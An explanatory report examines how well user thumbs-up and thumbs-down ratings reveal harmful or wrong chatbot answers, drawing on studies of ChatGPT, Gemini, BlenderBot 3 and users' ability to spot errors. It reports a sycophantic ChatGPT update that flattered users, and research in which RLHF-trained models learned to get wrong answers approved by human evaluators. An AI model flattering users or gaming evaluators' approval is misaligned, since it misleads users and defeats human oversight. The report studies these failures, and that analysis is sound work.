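# User ratings as a safety signal for deployed language models: what thumbs-up and thumbs-down can and cannot detect

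## What a rating records and what developers use it for

Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can rate individual responses, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon. The developers use these ratings to look for faults, choose between versions of a model and, in some cases, train the next version.

There is also a safety argument for collecting ratings, which is that users will tell the developer when something goes wrong. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) encouraged users to report problematic outputs and hoped to learn of "issues that we are not already aware of". It was particularly interested in harmful outputs that arise in ordinary use, and it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. The argument came under wide scrutiny in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering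 users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) linked the fault to the thumbs buttons.

### What happens after a click

When a user rates a single response, the developer receives more than that response. A signed-in Gemini user who clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" can then choose a reason, write a comment and include files uploaded earlier. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives "Offensive / Unsafe" as an example of a reason. The feedback also includes the surrounding conversation. For people who have turned off the setting that saves their chats, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the last 24 hours of chats as part of the context sent with feedback. The reason and comment are optional, so a reviewer may receive a long conversation with no explanation of the rating.

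OpenAI instructs ChatGPT users to report a safety problem by tapping thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Every other complaint starts with the same icon, so a user who stops after the first tap leaves at most a thumbs-down that developers can't distinguish from a complaint about length or tone. Companies that build chatbots on another company's tools face a similar problem. Google Cloud's format for storing a thumbs-down, for example, allows up to ten custom reason labels of up to 128 characters each, plus optional text. If the company doesn't create a label for danger, users can mention it only in the text box.

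Access and storage differ by company. Google has "specially trained teams" review feedback and keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may use it for analysis, research and training. OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and contractors see user content, and only to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, troubleshoot, handle legal matters, or improve its models.

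Rating a response can also change what the developer may do with the conversation. Users who have opted out of training can still rate responses, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that the company may then train on the whole conversation. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but a rating can allow it to train on a conversation. The owner of an Anthropic business account can turn off the rating buttons for every member, and Anthropic then receives no ratings from that workplace, whatever the model writes there.

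The design of the buttons imposes two further limits. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), which examined ChatGPT's feedback features, notes that only someone who has prompted the model can use them and that users cannot change a rating after submitting it. A bystander harmed by a response therefore cannot rate it, and a user who discovers a week later that an answer was wrong cannot correct the thumbs-up they gave it. OpenAI does offer a separate web form for reporting content.

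### Monitoring, release decisions and training

After release, developers can read individual reports or track aggregate measures. At OpenAI, automated systems and trained experts review user reports, according to the company's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Aggregate measures include the response rate (the share of responses that receive a rating) and the positivity rate (the share of rated interactions with a thumbs-up). A sudden fall in the positivity rate after an update suggests that users like the new responses less, but someone has to read comments and conversations to find out why. OpenAI collects ratings and also runs traffic monitoring, in which automated tools scan live conversations for signs of harm whether or not a user has rated them.

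Developers also use ratings to help decide whether to release an update. In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a random share of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) places this test near the end of the company's review, after fixed test sets, hands-on trials by staff and safety evaluations. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

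*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta compared a new version of a model with the old one using a heart emoji, which works much as a thumbs-up does. For each prompt, Meta recorded a 1 if the user clicked the heart on the response and a 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the reaction rate. Meta subtracted the old version's rate from the new version's, with a million prompts in each group, and checked whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

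Such a test compares averages, which can hide rare events. Suppose a new version gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 prompts and users ordinarily give a thumbs-down to 1% of responses. A million prompts would then produce about ten dangerous answers and 10,000 ordinary thumbs-downs, and the second figure would vary by about a hundred in either direction by chance. Even if every dangerous answer received a thumbs-down, ten more would be too few to notice in the total.

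Developers also use ratings to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called a reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training involves too many responses for people to judge them all, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict them. Its predictions serve as the reward. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers rank alternative responses by quality and built its reward models from those rankings.

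User ratings can replace or supplement trainers' judgements. Han and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart, given the response, the prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They labelled every response without a heart as 0, so giving no reaction counted the same as disliking the response. They then combined this score with helpfulness and safety scores that they had built from expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. They also proposed using the heart predictor to check a candidate model before release, by running it on a fixed set of prompts and holding it back if the predicted heart rate falls.

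Developers can also use ratings to reduce a particular fault. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI took responses that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added other labelled comparisons, and trained reward models to reduce hallucination (plausible but false statements) in GPT-4.

These uses all rely on explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. Developers also use implicit feedback, which they infer from what users do next. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* reports that the company trains the component that chooses which model answers a prompt partly on data about when users switch models themselves.

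### What a thumb might measure

A thumbs-up could mean that the user was satisfied, that the answer was correct, that it was safe for the user, or that it was safe for other people. These go together in many everyday exchanges, so it is easy to treat one as evidence of the others.

In one invented case, a person with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, which patients with this condition take once a week. The reply is friendly, clear and well organised, but it gives the weekly dose as a daily one. The person is relieved to have a plain answer and clicks thumbs-up. The rating accurately records the person's satisfaction, but it is badly wrong as a record of correctness or safety, because taking the drug daily can kill. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

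| Response | User's satisfaction | Correctness | Safety for the user | Safety for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly answer with a daily dose of a weekly drug | High | Low | Low | Not at issue |
| Accurate instructions for secretly tracking a former partner | High | High | Not at issue | Low |
| Refusal to give those instructions | Low | Not at issue | Not at issue | High |
| Blunt, accurate advice to see a doctor today | Low | High | High | Not at issue |

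Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons tend to record satisfaction. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline from Amazon's design system for web interfaces, uses them to ask users whether a response was helpful. After withdrawing its sycophantic update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which distinguished long-term usefulness from "whether you liked the answer in the moment". A rating may also reflect several considerations at once. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) assume that people evaluating responses to value-laden questions weigh competing values and rarely judge correctness alone. A single click cannot show which consideration decided the rating.

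### Sensitivity and precision

Sensitivity and precision measure how well thumbs-downs identify harmful responses. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that get a thumbs-down, and precision is the share of thumbs-downs given to harmful responses.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and users give a thumbs-down to 1,000 responses, including 10 of the harmful ones. The thumbs-down then has a sensitivity of 10% (10 of the 100 harmful responses) and a precision of 1% (10 of the 1,000 responses rated thumbs-down). A reviewer who read only the responses rated thumbs-down would have to read about 100 to find each harmful one, and would miss the other 90 harmful responses.

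There can be a trade-off between precision and sensitivity. If the reviewer reads only the complaints that users labelled unsafe, precision will probably rise, but sensitivity will fall because the reviewer misses harmful responses that received a thumbs-down with no label. A developer can estimate precision by reading a random sample of thumbs-downs. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires a count of all harmful responses, including those that nobody rated, so the developer has to look for harm by some means other than ratings. OpenAI has written that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That may well be true, but it does not establish either quantity, because what went wrong may be a refusal or a dull paragraph, and the remark does not cover harmful responses that received no thumbs-down.

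### The chain of conditions

The claim that users will tell the developer when something goes wrong is several claims joined together. For ratings to prevent serious harm from a fault such as the methotrexate answer, all of the following must hold:

1. The user can notice the fault. Here that means knowing, or checking, that the drug is a weekly one.
2. The user disapproves of it. A person who wanted instructions for tracking a former partner will notice that the model supplied them and be pleased.
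3. The user bothers to report it, and has a working button with which to do so.
4. The report stands out from other complaints, through a label, a comment, or a reviewer or program that recognises the danger in the conversation.
5. The report arrives before serious harm. If the patient learns of the error in hospital, a thumbs-down can at best protect the next person.
6. Someone at the developer acts on it, by correcting the model, adding a safeguard or withdrawing the update.

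A failure at any link breaks the chain, however strong the others are. Noticing, disapproving and reporting together largely determine sensitivity, and their probabilities multiply. If half of users noticed a fault, 80% of those disapproved, and 5% of those clicked thumbs-down, then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 gives a sensitivity of 2%. (The figures are invented, and the sum leaves out people who dislike a harmful answer for some unrelated reason.)

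The best argument for relying on ratings is that a popular chatbot has many users, so a sensitivity of 2% may be enough when the same fault recurs thousands of times and one well-labelled report would expose it. This applies to faults that at least some users can notice and object to. Having many users doesn't help detect an error that everyone who sees it mistakes for a good answer, nor does it ensure that a developer recognises the report or acts on it.

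## How few responses are rated, and by whom

Users leave most responses unrated. One of the few direct measurements comes from Google, where Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant for the company's programmers. Each response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. From more than 10,000 users, the researchers randomly sampled 372 who had each made more than ten requests, and analysed nine weeks of their use in spring 2025. These programmers made about 36,000 requests in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 of the replies (0.6%), or roughly one for every two programmers, and those ratings fell in 2% of the conversations.

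Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. This is plausible, since users get no immediate benefit from rating a response. The 0.6% figure comes from professionals using a work tool, and the rate for a consumer chatbot could be higher or lower.

Meta recorded a higher rate in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States on a public website. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed the first three and a half months of conversations, which contained about 2.8 million chatbot messages, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Users liked about 2.3% of these messages and disliked about 2.2%. (The paper's text gives 2.6% for likes, but its table shows that figure only for conversations with little offensive language.) Ratings came from 31% of users and appeared in 19%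 of conversations. Many visitors presumably came to try a research demonstration, which may explain why they rated more often than Google's programmers did.

BlenderBot 3's ratings are useful because Meta published the reasons users gave for disliking a message and had other people judge a sample of the same messages. Its error rates are only of historical interest because it was far weaker than current models.

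### What BlenderBot 3's users reported

Users who clicked thumbs-down on a BlenderBot 3 message could choose a reason from a short list. Meta later paid crowdworkers to judge whether messages were good or bad, using the majority view of three workers for each message. The table compares the users' judgements with the crowdworkers'.

| User's rating | Share of chatbot messages | Share of these that crowdworkers judged good |
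|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Liked | 2.3% | 89.7% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Disliked as off topic | 0.8% | 38.4% |
| Disliked for another reason | 0.2% | 70.5% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 0.1% | 45.8% |

Crowdworkers judged about half of the messages that users disliked to be bad, compared with 17.5% of the messages that nobody rated, so a dislike was evidence of a fault. But combining these judgements with the paper's message counts gives a rough estimate that users disliked only about 6% of all bad messages, whatever was wrong with them. A like carried less information, since crowdworkers approved of liked messages only slightly more often than of unrated ones.

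The crowdworkers could also be wrong, because they read the conversations as outsiders and could not know what each user had wanted. Xu and colleagues take the frequent disagreement as a sign that conversational responses are hard to judge.

The "inappropriate" label is the closest reason to a safety report. Users applied it to 0.1% of messages, whereas crowdworkers judged 1.1% of messages inappropriate. The true gap is probably wider, because crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 46% of the messages that users had labelled this way. If so, users labelled at most about 5% of the messages that crowdworkers would have called inappropriate. This estimate is rough because the 1.1% is based on only about 70 messages, and some users may have disliked an offensive message but picked a different reason.

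More worryingly, users in the same data applied the "inappropriate" label at almost the same rate in adversarial conversations (0.104%) as in others (0.099%), although crowdworkers judged the chatbot's messages inappropriate about four times as often in the adversarial ones (2.4% against 0.59%). The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if Meta's software flagged more than 5% of its messages, from either side, as offensive. The likely reason for the similar labelling rates is that many of the offensive messages were replies to people who were goading the chatbot or being abusive themselves, and someone who has worked to get an offensive reply has little cause to complain about it.

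The labels could still help a reviewer find examples. In an update a few days after launch, Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. One person could read those roughly 290 messages in a day or two, and even if half were false alarms, the rest would show what kinds of offensive remarks the chatbot made. Such examples also appeared in the press and on social media. Information Age's *Meta director calls new chatbot painful* reported that BlenderBot 3 had claimed that Donald Trump was still president and had produced antisemitic stereotypes, and reproduced a user's Twitter post from launch day about the chatbot's opinions of Meta's chief executive.

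### Who rates, and what moves them

The people who rate responses differ from those who don't. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, technical forums and a paid survey site. The sample does not represent ChatGPT's users. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35, 41% had used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT, and the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback. Just over half of those who had used the thumbs buttons said they used them in at least about half of their ChatGPT sessions. This is hard to reconcile with the logs from Google, even allowing for the many responses in one session. Either these respondents were unusually keen to give feedback or people overestimate how often they click.

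Among the survey's respondents, daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through ChatGPT, about a third said they had not known they could, which was the most common reason. Ratings may therefore underrepresent newcomers and occasional users, who may also be less practised at spotting a model's mistakes.

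The survey also asked 152 people who had written comments why they did so. Their main motives were to contribute to AI development, to comment on their own use of the product, to report a bug, and to suggest a feature. Social or ethical concern about an output was the least common of the listed motives. OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harmful outputs, and the comment window at the time included a checkbox for them, but respondents mostly saw their role as helping to improve performance. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design of the feedback features. Placing the buttons under an answer encourages users to judge how well that answer worked, and users have no obvious place to report a wider concern about the system. By May 2024 OpenAI had replaced the open text box shown after a thumbs-down with a list of categories, which may have changed what users report.

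Few people learn whether their feedback had any effect. Only 11% of those who had written comments said OpenAI had followed up with them, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reasons for writing.

### How a change in raters can look like a change in the model

Selection among raters would matter less for monitoring if it stayed constant, because the developer could ignore the level of the positivity rate and watch for changes in it. But the positivity rate depends on people's readiness to click as well as on what they think of the responses. Let *s* be the share of responses that users like, *u* the probability that they rate a response they like, and *d* the probability that they rate one they dislike. Then:

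positivity rate = *su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

Suppose users like 90% of responses, rate 0.5% of those they like, and rate 2% of those they dislike. The positivity rate is 69%. If the developer then makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and users start rating 1% of the responses they like, the positivity rate rises to 82%, even though the model has not changed and users still like 90% of responses.

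A change in the user base can have the same effect. Suppose programmers give a thumbs-up in 60% of their ratings and everyone else in 80%. If programmers' share of all ratings grows from a quarter to a half, perhaps because the company has launched a coding feature, the overall positivity rate falls from 75% to 70%. A developer who saw only the total might blame the latest update. Conversely, an influx of easily pleased users can hide a real decline.

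An A/B test removes part of this problem because both versions start with the same mix of people, and a new feature or a wave of newcomers affects both groups alike. Random assignment does not help if the new version changes who clicks. A warmer, more flattering version might draw thumbs-ups from people who would otherwise have rated nothing, raising its positivity rate even if they were just as satisfied with the old version. Comparing how often each group rates responses, as well as their positivity rates, would help detect this.

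*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns against comparing rates in rated conversations with rates in general traffic, but treats trends within the ratings as informative. Relying on those trends is reasonable as long as the mix of raters is fairly stable.

### Whether implicit feedback fills the gap

Developers may not need clicks, because a user's next message, such as "no, that's wrong", can show what they thought of the reply. Nam and colleagues tested this idea on the same Google conversations. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to score each follow-up message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and treated the score as a rating of the preceding reply. The model at first classified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the programmer's own words from the error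 log.

The method found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases overall and 85% of negative ones. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative follow-up, and in those the two signals agreed more often than expected by chance. Most of the roughly 200 ratings came where the next message showed no clear feeling or where there was no next message, so the buttons recorded some opinions that the text did not reveal.

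The method therefore does increase coverage, but mainly of faults that users notice. About a third of the conversations consisted of a single request, so the method could not assess them. That group would include programmers who left after one answer, whether it was faulty or perfect. Nam and colleagues point out that their scores measure perception, and that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

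Estimates of how common implicit feedback is depend heavily on what researchers count. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS, whose users were mostly comparing models. It labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages, nearly all of it negative. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, and found 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

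The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback, reasoning that a user who asks for labels on a chart was not fully satisfied with it. Peng and colleagues looked for messages that openly expressed a judgement. The narrower count is probably more useful for safety monitoring, since a request for chart labels gives little information about harm.

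Automatic detection also introduces errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of its selections were correct. Peng and colleagues used a newer model, checked 200 of its labels by hand, and found its positive and negative labels mostly accurate. Better models should reduce these errors, but they cannot recover an opinion the user never expressed or correct one that is mistaken.

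### When users object to a safe response

Both WildChat studies found that implicit feedback can be misleading about safety. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When they read examples, they saw users praising a model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to get it to do further harmful tasks.

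Peng and colleagues found that users sometimes complained when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. They were using follow-up messages to train a reward model, so these complaints would have trained it to penalize refusals. They therefore had a language model check the complaints and correct the examples where the refusal was justified. It corrected 572 of about 186,000 training examples.

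The corrections were few but had a large effect. On test prompts where refusal was the right response, the reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time. When the researchers trained it without the corrections, that figure fell to 28.5%, while its score on harmless prompts rose from 72% to 97%. Without the corrections, the model had learned to favour answering almost every request, which is dangerous when the request is harmful.

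These cases are a small part of all feedback. In Liu and colleagues' samples, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common among responses that drew complaints than among others. Most complaints were about poor answers. Developers may therefore lose little by ignoring the problem when they use implicit feedback to improve writing or code, but they can't ignore it when monitoring safety, because the misleading feedback is concentrated in the requests where safety is at stake.

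### OpenAI's measure of satisfaction

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published use of implicit feedback, covering about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. One of its automated classifiers labelled interactions Good, Bad or Unknown based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. The classifier's labels and users' direct feedback were both more positive for requests for information and advice than for other kinds of message.

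The overall ratio depends on what people use ChatGPT for as well as on the quality of its responses, so the rise doesn't prove that ChatGPT was getting better, though it may have been. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Over the year to July 2025, technical help fell from 12% of use to about 5%, which would raise the overall ratio even if the model hadn't changed. Images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would lower it.

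The measure's validation is also weak. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods, the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human labellers' agreement on interaction quality had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for conversation topics, and the two researchers who labelled Google's programmers reached 0.72. Kappa can be low when one answer dominates, as "Unknown" may have done here, so the labellers were not necessarily guessing. But they often disagreed about whether the user was satisfied, which makes their labels a poor standard for judging a classifier.

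The results also point in opposite directions, which is a further reason for caution. Clearly negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one at Google and seventeen to one in Peng and colleagues' sample, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found far more Good interactions than Bad. The users and products differ, but the definition of satisfaction probably matters too. OpenAI did not publish its classifier's instructions. Google's human labellers counted a smooth move to the next step as a sign of satisfaction, and a rule like that would make most people who don't complain look satisfied. The patient who believes the wrong methotrexate dose and then asks whether to take it with food would count as satisfied.

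### What sparse ratings are good for

The scarcity of ratings matters most for small deployments. With 200 ratings, a positivity rate of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a company whose chatbot is as busy as the Google sample could easily miss a five-point fall over nine weeks. For the largest chatbots, chance variation in the overall positivity rate would be negligible. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and if they rated responses as rarely as Google's programmers did, OpenAI would still receive about 16 million ratings a day.

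Collecting more ratings does not correct the bias from who chooses to give them. Ratings are most reliable for detecting frequent faults that nearly any user would recognise and dislike, such as garbled text, replies in the wrong language or answers that ignore the question. If thumbs-downs jump after an update, and neither the buttons nor the user base has changed, the developer has good reason to think something users can see has got worse.

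Ratings are weak evidence of how often a model causes harm, so a low rate of thumbs-downs is little reason to think the model is safe. If a fault mainly affects people who seldom rate responses, or people who wanted the harmful answer, it will barely change the number of thumbs-downs. To estimate how common a fault is, a developer needs people other than the users to judge a sample that includes unrated responses. Meta, for example, had crowdworkers judge about 6,000 BlenderBot 3 messages that nobody had rated.

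## Whether users can tell that an answer is wrong

Even a user who rated every response could report only the faults they noticed. Their chance of noticing a fault depends largely on when it becomes visible.

Users can spot some errors at once, such as a reply in the wrong language or code that crashes on its first run, while the rating buttons are still on the screen. Other errors are noticeable only if the user checks the answer. An answer that gives the weekly dose of methotrexate as a daily one reads as smoothly as a correct answer, so the patient would have to compare it with the leaflet or ask a pharmacist to find the mistake.

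Some errors become visible only after the user has acted on the answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that evidence of an error often comes late or is hard to interpret. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was to blame, and many historical, political and personal questions are never clearly settled. By the time the evidence arrives, the user has probably left the conversation.

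Different people can notice the same error at different times. A rheumatology nurse would see the methotrexate error immediately, a careful patient might find it by checking, and a patient who trusted the answer might not learn of it until they were in hospital.

### How a wrong answer looks on first reading

In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

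Correct answers scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The gap in trust between correct and wrong answers grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to almost two. Accuracy therefore strongly affected trust once participants knew whether the answer was right, but users usually don't know that when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a new answer.

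Participants rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others, whether the medical answers were correct or wrong. This apparent caution would therefore not have helped them spot a dangerous dose.

The experiment measured only first impressions. Participants could not ask a follow-up question or search the web, and the question was not their own. A real patient would have a box of labetalol with the prescribed dose on it and could compare the answer with that.

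### Learning whether an assistant is reliable

Users would not need to catch every error if they learned from experience which assistants to distrust. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

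The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four questions, a "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then adopted its answer.

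| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation | Helpful advisor | Mixed advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model as advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human as advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

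In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and came to rely less on the unhelpful advisor. But after being wrong on all four earlier questions, the advisor still changed the minds of 61% of participants on the fifth. Participants had been very unsure about that question, so they knew little that could counter the advisor's argument. In the second experiment, participants were not shown the correct answers, and the advisor's record no longer affected how much they relied on it.

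The third experiment randomly assigned students to see or not see the correct answers, which ruled out the possibility that the first two had different results only because they recruited different kinds of people. It was also a harder test for the advisor, because the fifth question was the one each participant had most confidently got right, with an average confidence of 95%. On that question, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the helpful advisor persuaded 67% of participants to give up their correct answer, and the unhelpful advisor, which was consistently wrong, persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

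Much of the persuasion came from the argument itself. In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation adopted the supposedly correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming it.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Across all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants on the first question, 83% of them switched to its answer. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it only when they learn of errors.

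These percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to state falsehoods, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. In Experiment 1, the average conversation lasted just over a minute. The effect of feedback is more reliable than the percentages, because it appeared both between the first two experiments and within the third.

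### Why noticing an error did not become distrust

Participants who received no feedback noticed some errors. In the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, 88% accepted its answer when it was true and 54% when it was false. The gap was similar over the first four questions of the third experiment. Yet on the fifth question, participants who had heard only false claims trusted their advisor as much as those who had heard only true ones.

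Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This was reasonable, because a disagreement shows that someone is wrong but not who. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. If they had clicked thumbs-down whenever the advisor contradicted a firm belief, they would often have marked down a correct answer.

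The design also hid half of the unhelpful advisor's errors. The participant had got two of the first four questions wrong, and the advisor agreed with those wrong answers. Without feedback, the participant would have taken this agreement as confirmation. Sycophantic answers are hard to notice for the same reason, since they repeat what the user already believes.

Recognising that an advisor was unreliable did not always stop people from following it. Participants in the first experiment rated the unhelpful advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still accepted its final answer. In the second, they estimated that the helpful advisor had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one, yet followed both equally often. This slightly favours explicit ratings, because a direct question can reveal doubts that people's behaviour doesn't show. But the third experiment weakens this point, because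 participants accurately estimated how often the advisor erred only when they had received feedback.

Participants also could not tell why an advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A user who reported such an advisor might well describe an ordinary mistake, and the developer would have no reason to suspect deception.

### Who checks, and whether checking helps

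Most chatbot users say they check answers at least occasionally. In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly, only 39 said they never checked, though just 14 said they always did. The most common reason for checking was to confirm information for their own use (58.5%), and 39% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. The most common methods were looking things up online and reading the sources the chatbot supplied.

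In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose initial answer was right for half the questions. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited, so the study did not rely on self-reports. Of the participants, 82 consulted non-AI websites for every question and 63 for none.

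Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to check. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, which seriously weakens the idea that users will find hidden errors.

Visiting more websites did not make participants more accurate, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which published sources conflict. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who knew more terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were also more accurate, although they checked no more often than others. Those who felt more familiar with the topic were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

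About half of the chatbots used a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, and only seven people mentioned tone when asked how they had decided what to trust. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, since warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy. If the effect is real, an update that made a chatbot friendlier could please users while making its errors harder to notice.

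People probably check answers less often in everyday use than they did in this study. Participants had a search button beside each answer, earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew that the extension was recording the sites they visited.

Developers can try to make errors easier to spot by adding factuality indicators, such as confidence labels or links to sources. Warren and colleagues tested five designs in their screenshot experiment, and all had small effects. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62, about the same difference as between correct and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the labels regardless of whether the answer was correct, so participants were as ready to believe a misleading label as an accurate one. None of the confidence designs made wrong answers easier to tell from right ones.

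A confidence label can also discourage checking. In interviews before the experiment, one person took "high confidence" to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so users didn't need to. Source links at least give users something to check, but the experiment could not test this because participants could not open them.

### Evaluators who were looking for errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could find mistakes when that was their job. The study hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The programmers had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on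 their own test cases.

The evaluators judged responses from small models before and after reinforcement learning that used an automatic substitute for human approval as the reward. In programming, for example, a program earned the reward if it passed two easy tests, because the researchers had found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. The table shows the results. Its figures for approval of wrong responses cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

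| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong responses approved before training | Wrong responses approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

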